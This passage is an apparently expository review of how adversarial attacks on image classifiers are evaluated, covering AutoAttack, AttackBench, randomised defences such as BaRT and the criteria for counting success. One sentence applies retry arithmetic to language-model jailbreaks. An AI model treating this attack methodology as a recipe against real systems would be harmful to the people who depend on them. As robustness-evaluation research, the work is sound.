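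Cross-entropy was the better loss in all nine cases, the opposite of the usual pattern on deterministic models. Croce and Hein point out that raising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class, which helps when an image has to fool the model on more than one random draw. These results are one reason they kept cross-entropy untargeted in AutoAttack.

Croce and Hein did run FAB on the JEM models, and the results support the decision to leave it out. At 8/255, accuracy was between 62.7% and 66.5% under FAB, but below 12% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. Square Attack was weaker still, with accuracy remaining at 73% or higher. On the model by Wang, Shi and Osher, the adapted Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%.

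Only the results for ME-Net and for Wang, Shi and Osher involve EOT. Croce and Hein attacked JEM-0 without averaging, because its randomness has little effect, and reused those adversarial images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. So six of the nine results cannot show how well averaging over 20 draws works, and the other three do not separate the effect of averaging from that of Auto-PGD.

According to the original figures, ten refinement steps raised JEM's robust accuracy at 8/255 by about 28 points, from 19.8% to 47.6%. Under Croce and Hein's attack, the gain was less than 4 points, even though they reused images computed for the version without refinement. An attack aimed directly at JEM-10 might have reduced the gain further.

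A randomised model's label can change between runs, so Croce and Hein could not apply the usual rule for combining attacks. For each image, they chose the adversarial example that the model misclassified most often in five runs, then measured accuracy on the chosen examples. Combining the attacks this way lowered both ME-Net figures by more than three points compared with the best single attack, so even two versions of Auto-PGD succeeded on different images.

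Rand mode still has much less variety than standard mode. Both of its attacks follow gradients, so it has no substitute for the gradient-free Square Attack if a randomised model also masks its gradients in some other way. It also uses 20 draws no matter how noisy the gradient is, and later tests found randomised defences whose robustness rand mode had badly overstated.

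## How strong each attack is on deterministic models

Attacks on deterministic models are easy to compare. When the perturbation budget is fixed, the stronger attack leaves the model with lower robust accuracy. When two minimum-norm attacks are compared, the stronger one finds smaller perturbations.

### Three losses under one optimiser

When Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on 43 deterministic ℓ∞ models, the DLR loss gave the lowest average robust accuracy, about one point below the margin loss and more than five below cross-entropy. But the margin loss was slightly stronger on most models. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, at least 18 had lower robust accuracy under the margin loss. DLR's lower average comes from five models where it beat the margin loss by 3 to 27 points. On the other 38, the margin loss was stronger by about 0.6 points on average.

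The next table shows robust accuracy under Auto-PGD for five CIFAR-10 models. The last two are among the five that favoured DLR.

| Model | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.5% | 60.5% | 60.6% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.6% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 78.9% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69.4% | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 67.8% | 63.8% | 36.6% |

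On the five models on which DLR worked best, ordinary PGD was strongest with very large steps of 2ε under all three losses, which is a sign of gradient masking. DLR is therefore useful mainly as a safeguard, since it can prevent a very large error on a model with masked gradients and usually weakens the attack by less than a point on an ordinary model.

The 27-point gap on Wang and Zhang's model was measured with Auto-PGD alone. Croce and Hein's 21-point maximum is for the same model, but it uses the best result for each loss among Auto-PGD and six fixed-step versions of PGD. The choice of loss made only a marginal difference for the six models trained for ℓ2 robustness.

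These results are for PGD with the margin loss, not the full Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no perturbation budget and also searches over c. When the loss stalls inside a small ℓ∞ budget, the full attack may still find an adversarial example further away. It can also fail where PGD would have succeeded, if the search over c fails.

### A reversed ranking

A weak attack does less harm if it overstates every model's robustness equally, because the ranking then stays the same. Two CIFAR-10 models in the 2020 tests show how unequal the overstatement can be. Carmon and colleagues trained one with additional data, and Zhang and Xu trained the other with adversarial interpolation training.

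| Attack at 8/255 in ℓ∞ | Carmon and colleagues | Zhang and Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation in the defence's own paper | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, one run | 61.74% | 71.40% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 66.88% |
| Auto-PGD with the margin loss, five restarts | 60.5% | 64.4% |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, five restarts | 60.64% | 49.40% |
| Targeted FAB | 60.12% | 38.99% |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 59.54% | 37.54% |
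| AutoAttack | 59.53% | 36.45% |

With the cross-entropy loss, the model by Zhang and Xu leads the model by Carmon and colleagues by almost 10 points, but it trails by 23 under AutoAttack. It also wrongly comes out ahead with the margin loss and, narrowly, under Square Attack. Changing the attack moves the result for Carmon and colleagues' model by about 7 points at most, and the result for Zhang and Xu's by 35.

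Of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the four with the highest robust accuracy under cross-entropy ranked 25th, 17th, 22nd and 16th under AutoAttack. The model by Carmon and colleagues, fifth under cross-entropy, ranked first under AutoAttack.

### The results for all 49 models

Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 points below the original paper's figure for 13 of the 49 deterministic models, and more than 30 points below for 8 of those 13. The median reduction was 3.9 points, so the typical original evaluation overstated robustness only moderately, though a minority were badly wrong. None of the six ℓ2 models had a reduction of more than 7 points.

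Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper reported for 45 of the 49 models. Targeted FAB alone did so for 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 21, and Square Attack for 17, including all nine MNIST models.

AutoAttack gave a lower figure than the published one for every model except one by Qin and colleagues, where its figure was 0.03 points higher. Qin and colleagues had tested that model with a variant of PGD that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which is far more computation than AutoAttack uses.

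AutoAttack came close to the true robust accuracy of one of the MNIST models. Zhang and colleagues had trained this model so that a verification method could prove a lower bound on its robust accuracy, in this case 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overstated the robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few models allow this check, and AutoAttack may not come as close on a large CIFAR-10 network.

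### How AttackBench scores an attack

AutoAttack does not include the Carlini-Wagner attack, so the 2020 tests do not compare the two directly. *AttackBench* compares the full Carlini-Wagner attack with Auto-PGD, FAB and newer minimum-norm attacks. It covers 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, but leaves out Square Attack and the complete AutoAttack ensemble.

Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Once an attack reaches the limit, the benchmark feeds it correct predictions and zero gradients, so it can't make further progress. The benchmark also saves the closest adversarial example found, because some implementations return their last image instead of their best one.

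To get distances from a fixed-budget attack, AttackBench searches over ten budgets for each image, and all ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

The benchmark then gives each attack an optimality score. It first takes the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found for each image, which gives the best available estimate of the true robustness curve. The score is

$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

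where ρ is the model's ordinary accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, A is the area under the curve that the attack produced, up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%. One that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

The five images from the first section have minimum distances of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The area under a robustness curve equals the average distance, so A* is 0.34. With ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 0.9, the product ρε₀ is 0.72. Suppose an attack finds the minimum distance for every image except the fourth, for which it finds 0.6 instead of 0.4. Its area is 0.38, and its score is 0.34/0.38, or 89%.

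The score depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If the hardest image's distance were 3 instead of 0.9, the same error on the fourth image would lower the score only to 98%. Small differences between high scores can therefore mean noticeable differences in distance on typical images.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack against newer attacks

Two of the newer attacks, DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm) and FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), avoid the search over c. They limit the size of the change, tightening the limit when the image fools the model and loosening it when the image does not. A single run can then approach the decision boundary from both sides, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack starts a new optimisation for each value of c.

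The ℓ2 scores below are for five CIFAR-10 models, with one good implementation of each attack.

| Model | Targeted Auto-PGD | DDN | FMN | FAB | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% |
| Certified defence | 78.6% | 88.7% | 85.2% | 86.1% | 58.2% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 92.0% | 97.9% | 93.7% | 97.4% | 81.3% |
| k-winners-take-all | 93.9% | 83.2% | 81.2% | 1.2% | 79.0% |
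| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 97.5% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Average | 92.2% | 92.9% | 90.8% | 75.4% | 81.8% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 3 points of the best attack in the table on the undefended model and the one with data augmentation, but was much further behind on the other three. It did far better than FAB on the k-winners-take-all network, where FAB had also failed in AutoAttack's tests.

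Targeted Auto-PGD nearly matched DDN on average, although it is designed for a fixed budget. An evaluator can therefore get good distances by running Auto-PGD at several budgets. No attack reached a perfect average in any norm, which supports combining several attacks.

The limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage. Most implementations allow 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c, so *AttackBench* had to shorten the search considerably. The scores show that the attack uses computation inefficiently, but not how it would compare with DDN if both ran until they stopped improving.

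In ℓ∞, the Carlini-Wagner attack was among the weakest attacks in the benchmark. One implementation averaged 62.5%, about the same as the one-step fast gradient sign method at 62.9%, while targeted Auto-PGD averaged 97.6%. This agrees with Carlini and colleagues' advice to start with PGD for ℓ∞.

*AttackBench* also found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient, so that its length does not determine the length of the step, and that the top-ranked ones all reduce their step size as they run. Few of the best attacks use Adam or momentum. The Carlini-Wagner attack does use Adam, and it needs the search over c because the balance between its two terms depends on the size of the loss gradient.

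### One attack, five programs

Researchers usually run an attack from a software library, and libraries differ in how they implement it. These are the results of five versions of the ℓ2 Carlini-Wagner attack on the model with data augmentation.

| Library | Images misclassified | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | 99.2% | 95.5% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Foolbox | 100% | 94.4% | 771 | 771 |
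| AdvLib | 99.9% | 94.4% | 801 | 799 |
| TorchAttacks | 72.9% | 84.4% | 553 | 553 |
| ART | 61.2% | 68.8% | 476 | 1,523 |

With no limit on the perturbation size, the attack should succeed on every image, but ART's version failed on almost 39% of them. Counting those failures as robust accuracy would give the model a score of almost 39%, compared with 0% under the Foolbox version.

*AttackBench* attributes part of such differences to how the code computes gradients. The loss contains a difference between two logits, and its gradient needs only one backward pass. Some code computes the gradient of each logit separately and subtracts one from the other, which gives the same result but takes two passes. If the total number of passes is fixed, the search then runs for fewer iterations.

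The choice of library can also change which attack looks best. On the model with confidence-calibrated training, the CleverHans version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 95.2%, ahead of targeted Auto-PGD at 92.0%. The AdvLib version in the earlier table scored 81.3%.

Auto-PGD's results vary just as much between implementations. In ℓ1, which measures the sum of the absolute changes, the original code averaged 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version averaged about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowance before the search could try smaller budgets.

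On ImageNet in ℓ2, AdvLib's version of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and the original code scored 36.2%. *AttackBench* notes that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original code uses cross-entropy. The loss may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions differ by only about 2 points on CIFAR-10 in ℓ2.

Some of the lower scores are doubtful. On the model with data augmentation, *AttackBench* lists a score of 70.9% for a TorchAttacks version of Auto-PGD. That attack made one forward pass, computed no gradients and was counted as successful only on the 7.6% of images that the model already got wrong. By the score's definition, it should have received zero. Scores are therefore most trustworthy for attacks that succeeded on nearly every image, and ART's 61.2% success rate is better evidence of failure than its score.

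*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) advises users to check an attack's code before relying on it, since the number of restarts or the choice of loss can change how robust a model appears. Users can test a library by running it on a model with a well-established result and seeing whether it reproduces that result.

### Cheaper substitutes for AutoAttack

On ordinary adversarially trained models, recent alternatives to AutoAttack are much faster and give nearly the same results. Melis and colleagues found that the two Auto-PGD components were enough in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. On their WideResNet, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, those two attacks broke 17.2% of the images using 1,709 passes per image, while the full ensemble used 8,112 passes and broke no more. FAB and Square Attack added nothing in ℓ2 on the other two robust networks either. The combined run that Al-Najjar and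 Jelasity proposed reduces computation further by replacing targeted Auto-PGD with a single untargeted run that is almost as strong.

A less careful shortcut leads to a somewhat larger error. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses fewer steps, and its robust accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. The paper argues that comparisons between its models remain fair because it tests them all in the same way. That holds only if the shortcut affects every model about equally. This is reasonable for similar adversarially trained networks, but weaker attacks ranked the models by Carmon and colleagues and by Zhang and Xu in the wrong order, even though both models faced the same attacks.

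When there are too many models to run a strong attack on all of them, a shorter one can help decide which to test further. Huang and colleagues needed 2.15 GPU-hours to run 10-step PGD on their 42 pretrained models and 41.03 GPU-hours to run 200 steps. A model's robustness after 10 steps did not predict how much of it would be lost with more steps, so they looked for a better indicator in the data from the short attack.

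An indicator called drift measures how much further ten steps lower the margin than one step does, divided by the fall in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts. For example, if the gradient predicts a fall of 2, but one step lowers the margin by 1.5 and ten steps lower it by 3, the drift is (3 − 1.5)/2 = 0.75. A high drift means that the attack gains a lot by changing direction along the way, so more steps will probably lower the margin further.

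Each model's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss of robustness. Seventeen of the 42 models lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. Huang and colleagues picked the 11 models with the highest drift, and all were among those 17. Picking 11 by survival rate found only five of the 17. These were standard pretrained models under very small budgets, so drift may predict the loss less well for models trained to resist attacks.

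### Stronger attacks and the RobustBench leaderboard

Small improvements in attack strength are easiest to see on RobustBench, because it lists both a model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has established. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ at 8/255, the newest from 2024, and 30 on its ImageNet leaderboard at 4/255.

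The two leading entries for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, show how much a further attack can matter. RobustBench gave these figures in April 2026:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, trained with 50 million synthetic images | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

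On the first model, AutoAttack is almost as strong as the best reported attack, MALT (Melamed et al., 2024). MALT improves on it by 0.01 percentage points, or one image in a test set of 10,000.

MeanSparse modifies a trained network by removing small variations in its internal features. Measured with AutoAttack, this raises robust accuracy by 2.1 points. BPDA replaces the gradient of a troublesome operation with that of a smoother approximation, and combining it with Auto-PGD reduces the modified network's robust accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the original network's.

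AutoAttack's error was 0.01 points on the first network and 2.5 points on the second, although the two differ only in the added operation. AutoAttack can therefore be accurate on ordinary adversarially trained networks but less accurate once a developer adds something that interferes with gradients. For this reason, RobustBench invites outside evaluations and treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

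### When EOT adds only cost

On a deterministic model, the gradients that EOT averages at each step are identical, so averaging them only adds computation. With 20 draws per step, the 1,000 Auto-PGD iterations that AutoAttack runs on a surviving image would take 40,000 passes instead of 2,000 and follow the same path. The Carlini-Wagner attack would also follow the same path, with each of its thousands of iterations taking 20 times as much computation.

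In the experiments by Melis and colleagues, switching EOT on raised the number of passes for the two Auto-PGD attacks on the WideResNet only from 1,440 to 1,447. Averaging 20 gradients at every step would have multiplied that number by about 20, so their setting cannot have averaged gradients this way, and the experiments do not measure the extra computation it requires.

Averaging can still help against a deterministic model if the attacker adds small random changes to the image, as in the attack on a discontinuous activation that Gao and colleagues re-examined. When the model's output jumps from one point to the next, averaging over these changes estimates the overall slope. This can be worth the extra computation, but it addresses shattered gradients rather than randomness in the model.

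## What counts as success against a randomised model

A randomised model can assign different labels to the same input on different random draws, so an evaluator has to decide which errors count before measuring robust accuracy.

### Four criteria and the attackers they fit

Let q be the probability that the model mislabels an altered image on a fresh prediction. Evaluators use four criteria for a successful attack.

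| Criterion | Score for one altered image | Attacker's situation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on one draw | 1 with probability q, otherwise 0 | One attempt and no retry |
| Average error over fresh draws | q | Many attempts, where the share that succeed matters |
| Wrong after averaging or voting | 1 if the combined prediction is wrong, otherwise 0 | A system that combines many draws before it answers |
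| Wrong at least once in k tries | 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ on average | Free retries, where one success is enough |

The first criterion fits an attacker who gets one attempt, for example because a website suspends any account that uploads a banned picture. The average success rate suits a spammer who sends one picture to thousands of inboxes, if each inbox's filter makes its own random draw. Whether to average the model's outputs or take a vote depends more on the defence than on the attacker. If the deployed system classifies 100 noisy copies of each image and takes a vote, the attacker has to change the result of the vote. The last criterion fits a thief who can hold the same photograph up to a stolen phone repeatedly until it unlocks.

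The first two criteria give the same robust accuracy on average, but a test with one draw per image is noisier. If q is 0.5 for every image, chance alone gives the result a standard deviation of 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 6.5 points on 60. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports three trials of an attack on a randomised defence, using the same 60 CIFAR-10 images each time. Robust accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one draw per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50 draws averaged per image.

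A system that combines a limited number of draws is still random, because a different set of draws may give a different label. For such a system, q is the chance that the combined prediction is wrong, and an evaluator must still choose whether to judge success on one prediction, an average over predictions, or k tries.

### A classifier that tosses a coin

Suppose a classifier tosses a fair coin for every prediction. An attacker changes its only input by δ, and the correct class's margin is then 1 − 10δ on heads and 1 + 6δ on tails.

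At δ = 0.15, the margin is −0.5 on heads and 1.9 on tails, so a single prediction is wrong half the time. Averaging the logits over many draws gives a margin of (−0.5 + 1.9)/2 = 0.7, so the combined prediction is right. In ten separate tries, the model avoids an error only if the coin lands tails every time, which has probability 1/1,024, so it errs at least once with probability 99.9%.

If every test image behaved like this one, robust accuracy at δ = 0.15 would depend almost entirely on the criterion:

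| Criterion | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong on one draw | About 50% |
| Average error over fresh draws | 50% |
| Wrong after averaging logits | 100% |
| Wrong at least once in ten tries | 0.1% |

The minimum distance also depends on the definition of success. An attacker who can retry freely needs only a δ above 0.1, which fools the model on heads. The average margin is 1 − 2δ, so an attacker who faces averaged logits needs a δ above 0.5, five times as large. No δ fools the model on both heads and tails, because an error on tails requires a δ below −1/6. If success required an error on every draw, this model would therefore count as perfectly robust.

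At δ = 0.15, a majority vote over any odd number of draws is wrong half the time, because a vote leaves out the model's greater confidence on tails.

### Attackers who can try again

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, examine an attacker who can resubmit the same input without penalty and needs to see only the label. They call this vulnerability to retries the Nag Factor, after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in.

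Suppose a randomised model classifies an image correctly with probability p on each try. It gets all N tries right with probability pᴺ, which shrinks as N grows unless p is 1. A developer can make the model deterministic by fixing its random numbers once and reusing them. Its expected accuracy on the first try stays the same, but further tries on the same image no longer lower its accuracy.

Lucas and colleagues measured this for randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, grouped the results into votes and simulated repeated submissions. The randomised version did worse than the version with fixed noise at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies the defence's developers used.

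The test images in this experiment were unaltered, so the noise alone caused the errors. An evaluator who counts any error in k tries should therefore apply the same rule to unaltered images. Otherwise the result includes mistakes that the model would have made without the attack.

Fixing the noise removes the defence's mathematical guarantee and lets an attacker who learns the noise optimise against it. In practice, PGD did about equally well against the fixed and random versions once each voted over about five copies. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a deterministic version.

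The arithmetic of retries is the same in tests of language models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of a request that succeeds on 1% of attempts, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

In some defences, the randomness affects only the attacker's search. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number before each answer. This changes the scores the attacker sees but never the label, so all four criteria agree on every image. The defence targets black-box attackers, who get up to 10,000 queries. Square Attack, limited to 1,000 steps, had a success rate of 40.48% with one query per step and 55.48% with ten queries averaged at each step. A white-box attacker could leave out the scaling.

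### BaRT and approximate gradients

Even with a suitable criterion, a weak search can make a randomised defence look robust. *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Raff et al., 2019) introduced BaRT, which applies a series of randomly chosen transformations to each image before classifying it. The pool has more than 20 transformations, including blurring, cropping, added noise and JPEG compression, and their order and strength are also random. Raff et al. reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of previous work.

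Some of these transformations have no useful gradient, so the attack in BaRT's evaluation combined EOT with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. BPDA computes the prediction with the real transformation t, but uses the gradient of a similar smooth function g on the backward pass. For rounding, g(x) = x is a natural choice because the rounded value stays close to x and the gradient becomes 1 instead of 0. BaRT's developers trained a small neural network to imitate each transformation and used that network as g.

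Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested how well these imitations worked. They had to rebuild BaRT because its developers could not release the code or the trained model. They ran 40 steps of PGD with EOT on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives robust accuracy for the full defence and for a version with only differentiable transformations.

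| Gradient used for the transformations | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation networks | 52.32% | 65.28% |
| Identity, g(x) = x | 36.49% | 41.25% |
| Exact where possible, imitation networks elsewhere | 25.24% | Not applicable |
| Exact throughout | Not possible | 26.06% |

Attacking full BaRT with exact gradients where possible halved the robust accuracy measured with the imitation networks. The networks gave even weaker attacks than the identity approximation, which ignores the transformations when computing gradients.

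Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several reasons. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input less than 11 pixels away, so the network cannot reproduce a crop that moves content much further across a 224-pixel image. The networks were trained on untransformed images but received partly transformed ones during the attack. Errors also build up because the attack multiplies the gradients of successive transformations, so one bad approximation can spoil the product.

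BaRT's developers looked for signs of misleading gradients. The gradients did not vanish or explode, but successive PGD steps became almost perpendicular as the number of transformations grew. The developers concluded that no single change to an image could fool the model under many combinations of transformations. Inaccurate or very noisy gradients would produce the same pattern, and the later results support that explanation.

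### A stronger attack on random transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues then built the most robust defence of this kind that they could, using only transformations with usable gradients. They started with 33 types and tuned the settings with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search that uses earlier results to choose what to try next. The final Imagenette model draws 14 transformations from 18 types for each of 20 copies of an image, then averages the class probabilities across the copies. They averaged probabilities because a majority vote gave poor ordinary accuracy and averaging logits gave poor robustness.

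They computed each adversarial image once, then classified it in ten runs with fresh random numbers and reported the average accuracy. This is the average-error criterion, applied to predictions that each combine 20 draws. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12% | 89.04% |
| AutoAttack, standard mode with EOT | 61.13% | 85.46% |
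| Baseline, PGD with EOT | 33.83% | 70.79% |
| New attack | 29.91% | 6.34% |

On Imagenette, the choice of attack determines whether the random transformations look more or less robust than a deterministic model. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 37.10%. The random transformations seem to give almost twice that under the baseline attack, but only about a sixth of it under the new attack. On CIFAR-10, the new attack improved on the baseline by only 4 points, and the defence was less robust than adversarial training, which had 45.30%, even under the baseline attack.

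The new attack differs from the baseline in four ways, the first of which is the loss. The baseline computes cross-entropy for each draw and averages the results, while the new attack averages the logits and then applies the margin loss.

The attack also alters the backward pass, which computes gradients. In the target, a residual network, each block adds a correction R(x) to its input x. In simplified form, the exact gradient through a block is 1 + R′(x), and the attack uses 1 + 0.5R′(x) instead. A path through the corrections of ten blocks then contributes only about a thousandth as much to the gradient as it usually would. Sitawarin and colleagues borrowed this method from attacks designed to transfer between models, because each draw acts like a slightly different model and the image must fool the model on draws not used in the search.

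A third change is the optimiser, AggMo. Ordinary momentum keeps a running total of past steps and shrinks it by a constant factor μ each time. The best μ varied between defences, so AggMo keeps B totals with different factors and follows their average:

$$v_b \leftarrow \mu_b v_b + \mathrm{sgn}(G), \qquad x' \leftarrow x' + \frac{\gamma}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b$$

G is the gradient of the loss and γ is the step size. A factor of 0.9 gives a memory of roughly 10 steps, and a factor of 0.99 gives one of roughly 100, so errors from individual draws can cancel.

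All draws within one step apply the same types of transformation in the same order, though their strengths vary. This makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy.

The new attack is a modified PGD that uses EOT and the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. It is not the full minimum-norm Carlini-Wagner attack, so its advantage over AutoAttack is weak evidence of how that attack would perform on this defence.

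### What each part contributed

On Imagenette, Sitawarin and colleagues report these results for partial versions of the attack:

| Version | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 70.79% |
| Baseline with a shared order of transformations | 51.44% |
| New loss and backward pass, without momentum | 51% |
| AggMo without the new loss | 23% |
| Full attack | 6.34% |

The shared order alone lowered accuracy by 19 points. Every attack in the study except the baseline used it, so comparing them with the baseline overstates the effect of the other changes. Without momentum, the new loss and backward pass did about as well as the baseline with a shared order. They seem to have helped mainly in combination with AggMo, which made the largest difference. The comparison is rough, though, because the runs may have differed in length.

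A separate set of tests shows how each loss responded to more computation. The last three rows use the shared order.

| Loss | 200 steps, 5 draws | 200 steps, 20 draws | 800 steps, 10 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.81% | 76.06% | 71.70% |
| Cross-entropy on average probabilities | 73.82% | 68.51% | 65.06% |
| Margin loss on average logits | 70.67% | 62.48% | 58.26% |
| The same, with the altered backward pass | 66.93% | 59.61% | 51.68% |

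Quadrupling the number of draws did not strengthen the baseline attack, but it strengthened the other three by 5 to 8 points. An evaluator who tested only the baseline might have concluded that five draws were enough and that the remaining robustness was real.

The researchers trace these differences to how much the gradient varies between draws. They measured the variance of the gradient's signs, which are +1 or −1, so a variance of 1 would mean the signs were as random as coin tosses. The baseline's variance was 0.97, and the shared order reduced it to 0.94. Attacks with lower variance were consistently stronger. Even the full attack needed more than a thousand steps for accuracy to begin levelling off, and Sitawarin and colleagues advise using at least a few thousand against such defences.

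Their attack requires differentiable transformations, so it doesn't apply directly to the original BaRT. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) kept the non-differentiable transformations and attacked BaRT on CIFAR-10 with momentum and EOT. With ten transformations per image, robust accuracy was 43.2% or 23.2%, depending on the attack's settings. Under Auto-PGD and a momentum attack without EOT, it was between 59.5% and 70.8%.

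### Why AutoAttack stops too soon

AutoAttack usually stops working on an image as soon as the model misclassifies it. This saves time on a deterministic model, where further work could not change the result. On a randomised model, the error may be due to chance, but the attack still stops and its later components skip the image, so it doesn't go on to look for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image on most draws.

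In the coin-tossing example, suppose the budget is 0.6 and the attack raises δ in small steps. If the coin lands heads, the first error can come soon after δ passes 0.1. An attack that stops at 0.11 returns an image whose average margin is 0.78, so a model that averages logits will classify it correctly. Continuing to 0.6 would have lowered the average margin to −0.2 and made the averaged prediction wrong.

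The same early stop can make an attack look stronger than it is if the evaluator doesn't retest the saved image. Sitawarin and colleagues scored AutoAttack both ways on Imagenette, where accuracy without an attack was 89.04%. The middle column counts an image as broken if the model misclassified it at any point during the attack.

| AutoAttack version | Any error during the attack | Fresh draws afterwards |
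|---|---|---|
| Standard mode, 10 draws | 77.34% | 85.46% |
| Rand mode, 20 draws | 83.83% | 88.62% |

Standard mode appeared to lower accuracy by 11.7 points, but the reduction was only 3.6 points on fresh draws. For rand mode, which was designed for randomised models, the reduction shrank from 5.2 points to 0.4.

AutoAttack was weaker than the baseline even when every lucky error counted as a success, leaving robust accuracy at 77.34% compared with the baseline's 70.79%. Early stopping is therefore probably not its only weakness here. Its gradient attacks run for 100 iterations per target, far fewer than the new attack needed, and the tests do not separate the effect of this limit from that of early stopping.

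Counting any error during an attack also differs from giving an attacker k tries. The attack checks a different image at each step, and the number of checks depends on its settings. To model retries, an evaluator should fix k in advance and resubmit the finished image k times. Sitawarin and colleagues note that the best attack there would be very different from EOT, because an attacker who needs only one error cares much less about the average. In the coin-tossing example, such an attacker can ignore tails.

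### How many draws confirm an error

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, deal with lucky errors by treating the randomised defence as a deterministic classifier. If T(x) is the randomly transformed image and f gives the logits, they define the classifier as

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

The logits F(x) are averages over every possible random draw, so F always gives the same image the same label. Nobody can compute F exactly, but averaging enough draws approximates it closely. An adversarial example is an image that F misclassifies, even if the model labels it correctly on some draws.

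The defence by Hill and colleagues tries to remove an attacker's changes with an energy-based model, a network that assigns lower energy to images that resemble its training data. It moves the image towards lower energy and adds a little noise, repeats this 1,500 times, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They found many images whose label varied when they averaged the classifier's output over about 10 runs of this process but was consistently correct with about 150. Other evaluations typically used 10 to 30 runs.

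The coin-tossing model shows why averaging over few draws is risky. At δ = 0.15, an average over 15 draws is wrong only if at least 12 land heads, which happens 1.8% of the time. An attack that makes this check at each of 50 steps has a 59% chance of at least one false success, even if the image never changes. Using 150 draws makes a false success practically impossible at this δ, but it is not enough closer to the boundary. At δ = 0.45, where the true average margin is 0.1, an average over 150 draws is still wrong about 34% of the time.

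Checking 150 draws at every step would cost too much, so Hill and colleagues use two stages:

1. Compute the prediction and the gradient from 15 draws.
2. If the prediction is wrong, classify the same image again with 150 draws.
3. Record a success only if the second prediction is also wrong. Otherwise, take the next step and continue.

A lucky error therefore no longer ends the search. Using more than 20 to 30 draws per step barely improved the attack, so finding a good direction took far fewer draws than confirming an error. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that some of the successes in their longest runs were probably still due to chance.

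Under this procedure, with EOT and the identity form of BPDA, the defence kept 54.90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, above the 45.8% listed for standard adversarial training.

Du, Hill and Cai warn that counting the first misclassification during an attack can overstate its success. They tested DiffAttack, which targets defences that clean images with a diffusion model. Its developers had reported that it cut one such defence's accuracy to 46.88%. Du, Hill and Cai later ran it on 510 images of their own, saved the attacked images and classified each one with fresh random draws. Accuracy was 55.49% with one draw per image and 61.57% with 50 draws averaged. The images differed from those in the original test, so the final check with fresh draws may not explain the whole gap.

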